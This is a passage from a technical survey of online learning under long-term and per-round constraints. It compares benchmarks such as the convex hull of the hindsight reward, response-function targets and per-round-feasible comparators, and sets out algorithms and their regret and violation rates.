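Kveton, Yu and colleagues, in *Online Learning with Expert Advice and Finite-Horizon Constraints* (2008), had already used the same recording with a stricter constraint. They required the average delay to stay within its limit in every ten-second window, which suits a user who would notice a bad minute even if the next hour made up for it. Their learner chooses among N ready-made power-saving policies using exponential weights. They call it lazy because it may switch policies only once every L rounds. If every policy meets the limit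 in every window and switches fall only between windows, the learner never violates the constraint. With a suitable step size, its total regret against the best policy over T rounds is at most √(2TL log N).

This is consistent with the impossibility of matching r*, because each policy in the comparison must meet the limit in every window, not just on average over the whole game.

The evidence in this earlier paper is somewhat broader. Besides MobileMark, Kveton and colleagues used a 30-minute recording of heavier work in programs such as Photoshop, and they averaged ten simulations. They measured the share of time the processor spent in low-power states. The lazy learner came within two percentage points of the best of its six policies and beat the worst by as much as seven. On the heavier recording, the standard method of powering down after a fixed idle time achieved at most 5 per cent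 while meeting a delay limit of 0.06. The lazy learner achieved more than six times as much.

### Reaching the hull without projection

Bernstein and Shimkin found an efficient strategy that does attain r^c. They circulated it in 2013 and published it in 2015 as *Response-Based Approachability with Applications to Generalized No-Regret Problems*. The learner keeps two running averages, one of its actual payoff vectors and one of target points that it constructs inside S. Let g be the second average minus the first. In each round the learner does the following:

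1. It takes the inner product of every payoff vector with g, which turns the vectors into single numbers, and solves the resulting zero-sum game. The solution consists of an optimal mixed action p for itself and an optimal mixed action q′ for an imaginary opponent.
2. It plays p against the real Nature.
3. It computes p*(q′), the best constrained reply to q′, and adds the expected payoff vector of p*(q′) against q′ to the average of target points.

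Every target point lies in S, so their average does too. The learner therefore approaches S if g shrinks to zero. By the minimax theorem, p secures at least the value of the scalar game whatever Nature does, and no reply to q′ can exceed that value. Measured in the direction of g, the actual payoff is then at least as large as the new target point. If g_n is the gap after n rounds and D is the largest distance between two payoff vectors, it follows that

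n²‖g_n‖² ≤ (n−1)²‖g_{n−1}‖² + D²,

and adding up these inequalities gives ‖g_n‖ ≤ D/√n.

With a reward and a single penalty that both range from 0 to 1, D is at most 2, however many actions the players have. The average is then within 0.01 of S after 40,000 rounds. This bound applies to expected payoffs given the learner's mixed actions. Randomness in the actual draws adds a further error of order 1/√n. Wherever r^c has a bounded slope, the shortfall in reward shrinks at the same rate.

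In each round, the learner solves the program for r* at one distribution. It never has to compute r^c, because the convex hull arises from averaging these solutions. The scalar game can be solved as a linear program, and so can the program for r* when linear inequalities describe T.

| Strategy | Rounds for error ε | Main work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to forecasts on a grid | (1/ε)^Θ(m) | exponential in m |
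| Replies to forecasts by Peng's method | about m^(1/ε²) | about m log(1/ε) operations, and p* |
| Replies to forecasts by Fishelson and Mohri's method | m^O(1/ε) | about m log²T operations, and p* |
| Response-based strategy of Bernstein and Shimkin | order 1/ε² | one matrix game, and p* |

The error is the average calibration error in the rows on forecasts and the distance to S in the last row.

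A drawback of the basic strategy is that it steers the average towards the target point even when the learner is already earning more than that point's reward. Bernstein and Shimkin correct this by setting the reward component of g to zero whenever the average reward exceeds that of the target points. If the constraints are simple upper limits, Bernstein and Shimkin also set to zero the component for any penalty that is already below its target.

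Their result settles whether a learner can attain the hull at the rate t^(−1/2) and whether it can do so with reasonable computation, both of which the 2009 paper left open. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz later gave another strategy without projections, which plays in blocks of rounds. Neither strategy can improve on the exponent of 1/2, because it is already the best possible without constraints.

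## Other benchmarks a learner can aim for

The 2009 optimality theorem for the convex hull covers a single reward, a single penalty and continuous benchmarks that depend only on Nature's frequencies. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz later allowed objectives with several components and found targets that can improve on the hull's counterpart in that setting. Later researchers in online convex optimisation compare the learner with a more restricted choice in hindsight, which lets them prove faster rates and stricter limits on the penalty.

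### Unknown games

In an unknown game, Nature assigns a payoff vector to each of the learner's actions in every round. The learner picks an action and receives the corresponding vector. The learner doesn't know a payoff function, and there need not be one. In the basic version, the learner sees the vectors for all its actions after each round. If it sees only the vector for the action it picked, it can estimate the others by trying every action occasionally. The games in the earlier sections are a special case in which Nature's action b selects a column of known matrices.

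The learner also has a target set for its average payoff, but it may be unable to reach that set. It aims to get as close to the set as the best fixed mixed action in hindsight would have. An example from the paper shows why this isn't always possible. The learner has two actions and incurs two kinds of loss, and its overall loss is the larger of the two averages. Nature can choose L, R or any mixture of them.

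| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Action one | losses (3, 4) | losses (4, 3) |
| Action two | losses (0, 5) | losses (5, 0) |

The target set contains all pairs of losses where both are at or below zero, and the overall loss is the distance to this set. Against L alone or R alone, the best reply is action one, at a distance of 4. At the midpoint between L and R, action one gives losses of (3.5, 3.5) and action two gives (2.5, 2.5), so the best distance in hindsight is 2.5.

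No learner can guarantee both figures. Suppose Nature plays L until the learner's average is close to (3, 4), which is necessary for the distance to fall to 4, and then plays R for the same number of rounds. If the learner uses action one in a fraction γ of the R rounds, its average over both phases is about (4 − γ/2, 2 + 3γ/2). The first number is never below 3.5, so the learner misses the hindsight target by at least 1. Nature can repeat this indefinitely.

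Since small distances are now good, the counterpart of the convex hull is a concave relaxation, the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below the hindsight distance. That distance is 4 at both ends and never higher, so the relaxation is 4 everywhere. Yet a learner that always plays action one ends at 3.5 at the midpoint and never does worse than 4. (Lemma 4 in the longer version of the paper says that such a constant strategy improves on the hindsight distance. It should say the relaxation, as the proof does.)

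### Targets built from a response function

Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz define better targets with a response function Ψ, a rule giving the mixed action the learner would play if it knew Nature's payoffs in advance. Let m be the list of average payoff vectors, one for each action, and let Ψ(m)·m be the expected payoff vector of the reply Ψ(m). The target distance at m is

sup { distance from Σ λ_i Ψ(m_i)·m_i to the target set : λ_i ≥ 0, Σ λ_i = 1, Σ λ_i m_i = m }.

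As with the hull, Nature splits m into phases in the worst possible way, and the learner replies to each phase separately. The relaxation averages the distances of the phases' payoff vectors from the target set, while the new target takes the distance of the average payoff vector. Distance to a convex set is a convex function, so the distance of an average is at most the average of the distances. The new target is therefore never worse than the relaxation if Ψ is the best reply in hindsight and the target set is convex.

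In the example it is strictly better. The replies to L and R each have a distance of 4, but their losses (3, 4) and (4, 3) average to (3.5, 3.5), so the target at the midpoint is 3.5. A poor response function can still do worse than the relaxation. For example, always replying with action two gives 5 at both L and R.

How to choose Ψ is unclear in general. Putting a constant weight x on action one gives a distance of 5 − x at the ends and 2.5 + x at the midpoint, so reducing the distance in one place increases it by the same amount in the other. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove that each of these targets is optimal, in the sense that any attainable target that is smaller somewhere is larger somewhere else.

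The best reply in hindsight does not always give an optimal target. In the paper's second example, each of two actions has a single payoff between −1 and 1, and the learner wants its average payoff to be near zero. When both actions average zero, the relaxation allows a distance of 1 and the target from best replies allows 1/3. A learner that picks its action by a fair coin toss each round averages zero, apart from random fluctuations, and its target is nowhere worse than the one from best replies. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz prove that every unknown game has at least one optimal target, but their proof does not construct one. They leave open whether some response function always yields an optimal target.

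### A strategy that plays in blocks

One strategy attains the target for any response function. It divides play into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on rounds, and in block n the learner does the following:

1. It adds up all the payoff vectors it has received and subtracts what it would have received by playing Ψ's reply to the average payoffs of each earlier block. The result is the discrepancy δ.
2. It gives each action a score, the inner product of the action's payoff vector with −δ, and runs a fresh copy of a standard regret-minimising algorithm on these scores for n rounds.
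3. It computes Ψ's reply to the average payoffs of the block just finished and updates δ.

The regret minimiser scores almost as well over the block as any fixed mixed action, including Ψ's reply to the block, which the learner could not have known when the block began. The new block therefore adds little to the discrepancy in δ's current direction. The squared length of δ grows by an amount of order n² in block n, so after n blocks it is at most of order n³. About n²/2 rounds have passed by then, so the discrepancy per round is at most of order n^(3/2)/n² = n^(−1/2), or T^(−1/4) in terms of the total number of rounds T. The blocks are one way of splitting Nature's payoffs into phases, so the average of the replies is always within the target distance.

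This rate is slow. With two actions and a reward and penalty between 0 and 1, the proof guarantees an error of 0.01 only after more than a trillion rounds. Bernstein and Shimkin's strategy needs 40,000 in a known game, though it aims only for the hull. (The theorem as printed omits a factor for the size of the payoffs that its proof requires.)

The strategy has to group rounds into blocks because a learner cannot match the rewards of replies to single rounds. If independent fair coin tosses give each of two actions a reward of 0 or 1, the better action in each round averages 3/4, while every learner averages 1/2. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz argue that no strategy that tracks the replies to these blocks can improve on the rate T^(−1/4). An abstract theorem implies that some strategy reaches the target at the rate T^(−1/2), but it gives no practical way to compute one. The block strategy takes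 little computation, since it evaluates Ψ only about √(2T) times in T rounds.

### The same targets under sample-path constraints

To handle penalties, the learner includes them in the payoff vector and uses a response function whose replies always meet the limit. By Corollary 15 of the paper, the block strategy then brings the average penalty to the allowed set and the average reward to within its target distance, both at the rate T^(−1/4). As with calibrated forecasts, the penalty part holds because every reply meets the limit on its own and the allowed set is convex. The corollary requires such a reply to exist for every m. This requirement is Assumption 2 in the longer version, but the formula there has the reward matrix G where it should have the cost matrix C.

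The new targets bring no gain for the single reward of the 2009 paper. The distance to the highest possible reward is linear in the reward, so the learner gets the same result by averaging before or after measuring that distance. Best replies give exactly the hull, which agrees with the 2009 optimality theorem.

The same reasoning applies with several penalties. A reply that meets every limit against q earns at most r*(q), so no target of this kind is above the hull. In the earlier game with limits on power and delay, the hull was zero, but the learner could still guarantee min(q, 1−q), which no response function that meets both limits can produce. Improving on the relaxation requires an objective that is not linear in the payoffs, such as the larger of two losses.

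### Comparators that meet the limit in every round

Online convex optimisation with long-term constraints usually uses a lower benchmark. After the learner picks a point x_t, Nature reveals a convex loss f_t and a convex constraint function g_t. A point x meets that round's constraint if g_t(x) ≤ 0. In the earlier games, x_t is the learner's mixed action, f_t is minus its expected reward, and g_t is its expected penalty minus the limit.

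The per-round-feasible comparator is the best fixed x that satisfies g_t(x) ≤ 0 in every round. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites the 2009 impossibility result as the reason for using it.

In the two-column game used to prove that result, the penalty is always −1 in column one, and in column two it is 2p − 1 for a learner who puts weight p on row one. Once column two has appeared, a comparator that must satisfy the constraint in every round can put a weight of at most 1/2 on row one. Its average reward is then (1−q)/2, where q is the frequency of column two.

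| q | Best in hindsight, r*(q) | Convex hull | Per-round-feasible comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

At q = 1/2, hindsight promises 1, the learner can guarantee 1/2, and the comparator earns 1/4.

In these finite games, the per-round-feasible comparator's reward is never higher than the value of the convex hull of r* at q. If p meets the limit against every action Nature uses, then p also meets the limit against each part q_i of any split of q. Its reward against each part is therefore at most r*(q_i), so its overall reward is at most the hull's value at q.

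The gap can be large even when Nature almost never uses the troublesome action. If column two appears once in a million rounds, r* is still 1 and the hull is almost 1, but the comparator's reward drops to about 1/2. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) make a related objection in *Cautious Regret Minimization*, that an adversary that adds even a small violation may leave no qualifying action. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) also calls this class of comparators very restrictive, because the class excludes strategies that balance their budget over a longer period.

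### Meeting the limit over windows

Liakopoulos and colleagues proposed an intermediate comparator, the K-benchmark. It is the best fixed action whose total constraint value is at most zero in every window of K consecutive rounds. With K = 1 it is the comparator that satisfies the constraint in every round, and with K = T it has to satisfy the constraint only over the whole game, as in the 2009 benchmark.

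Unlike r* and the hull, the K-benchmark depends on the order of Nature's moves. If Nature alternates between the two columns, every window of two rounds contains one of each, so the comparator can always play row one and earn 1 per round, twice the hull. If Nature instead plays each column in one long stretch, and K is at most the length of the column-two stretch, some windows contain only column two. The comparator must then keep its weight on row one to at most 1/2, and it earns 1/4 per round, half the hull.

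A longer window does not always help the comparator. When the columns alternate and K = 3, some windows contain column two twice, which limits the weight on row one to 3/4 and the reward to 5/8. Liakopoulos and colleagues give a similar example with advertising prices, in which a window of two rounds allows a larger investment than a window of three.

Their algorithm, cautious online Lagrangian descent, keeps a running total of the constraint values, which rises when the learner exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the learner is under it. In each round the learner takes a gradient step to reduce a weighted sum of the loss and the constraint. The running total is the weight on the constraint and a chosen number V is the weight on the loss, so a smaller V makes the learner more cautious. The total regret against the K-benchmark is of order KT/V + √T, and the total violation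 is of order √(VT).

Total regret and total violation both grow more slowly than T if V is much larger than K and much smaller than T. Such a V exists whenever K/T tends to zero. For a fixed K, choosing V = √T gives regret of order √T and violation of order T^(3/4). The 2009 result rules out a general guarantee of this kind when K = T.

A comparator can also choose a new distribution over actions in each separate window of w rounds, while keeping to a budget in each. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* studies this comparator in bandits with knapsacks, a related problem where the learner has to stop once its budget runs out. The learner's regret is of order T/√w + √(wT), up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. The bound is smallest, of order T^(3/4), when w is about √T.

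### What the weaker comparator buys

Against the per-round-feasible comparator, learners can satisfy a stricter requirement, known as a bound on hard violation. It limits the growth of

Σ_t max(0, g_t(x_t)),

in which slack from one round cannot offset an excess in another, as it can under the sample-path constraint.

This stricter requirement lowers what any learner can earn. Suppose Nature picks the column by a fair coin toss in each round of the two-column game. Any weight above 1/2 on row one adds to the hard violation whenever Nature picks column two. To make the total violation grow more slowly than T, the learner must keep its average excess over 1/2 close to zero, so its expected reward is at most about 1/4 per round. The comparator's 1/4 is the most a learner can guarantee at q = 1/2 under this rule, although it is only half the hull's value there.

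The main algorithms are primal-dual methods, which adjust the learner's action and a price on violations together. In the version that Sinha and Vaze published in 2024, the learner adds each round's hard violation to a total Q and sets the price to γ exp(γQ), with γ = 1/(2√T). It then takes a gradient step on the loss plus the price times the violation. In outline, as Yu and colleagues explain, the analysis shows that

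regret + ½ exp(γQ) ≤ a term of order √T + Σ_t (price in round t) × max(0, g_t(x*)),

where x* is the comparator. If x* meets the limit in every round, the last sum is zero, and the regret is at most of order √T. Regret cannot fall below a negative multiple of T either, so exp(γQ) is at most of order T and Q is at most of order √T log T. A comparator that meets the limit only on average can make the last sum large, and the argument fails.

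| Method | Comparator's constraint | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2017 | every round | √T | T^(3/4) |
| Liakopoulos and colleagues | every window of K rounds | KT/V + √T | √(VT) |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | every round | √T | √T log T, hard |
| Yu and colleagues | every round | √T | √T log T, hard |

Yu and colleagues' method does not require the learner to know T in advance, and its regret falls to order log T when the losses are strongly convex. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* had already removed the need to know T, in a model where Nature sees the learner's current point before choosing the loss and the constraint.

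Other work improves the rates in special cases. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) gives bounds that shrink as the learner's predictions of the losses and constraints improve. In two dimensions, *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) reduces the violation to order T^(1/3) while keeping regret at √T.

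Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, require the learner itself to meet the limit in every round, with high probability. The constraint is a fixed but unknown function that the learner observes only with noise. The learner starts with a set of actions it knows are safe. For linear losses and constraints, their algorithm has regret of order √T, improving on the best earlier bound of order T^(2/3).

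The learner can compete with a stronger comparator if Nature does not control the constraints. Yu and colleagues also consider constraint functions drawn independently from one unknown distribution, with losses that may still be arbitrary. The comparator then has to meet the limit only in expectation. The learner sets the weight on each constraint before seeing it, so the comparator's weighted constraint values sum to at most zero in expectation, provided that slack counts as well as excess. With a correction to the running total, the expected regret is of order √T and the expected violation is of order √T log T, where slack in some rounds can now offset excess in others. Earlier methods with these rates needed an extra assumption, such as Slater's condition, which requires an action that meets the limit in expectation with room to spare.

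In some problems, the per-round-feasible comparator's reward matches the convex hull. Gibbs and colleagues, for example, attained the hull in their auditing problem by adapting the price updates of Yu and colleagues. The hull there equals the reward of a fixed randomised rule that meets the limit in every round, because it lets each error escape review with exactly the permitted probability.
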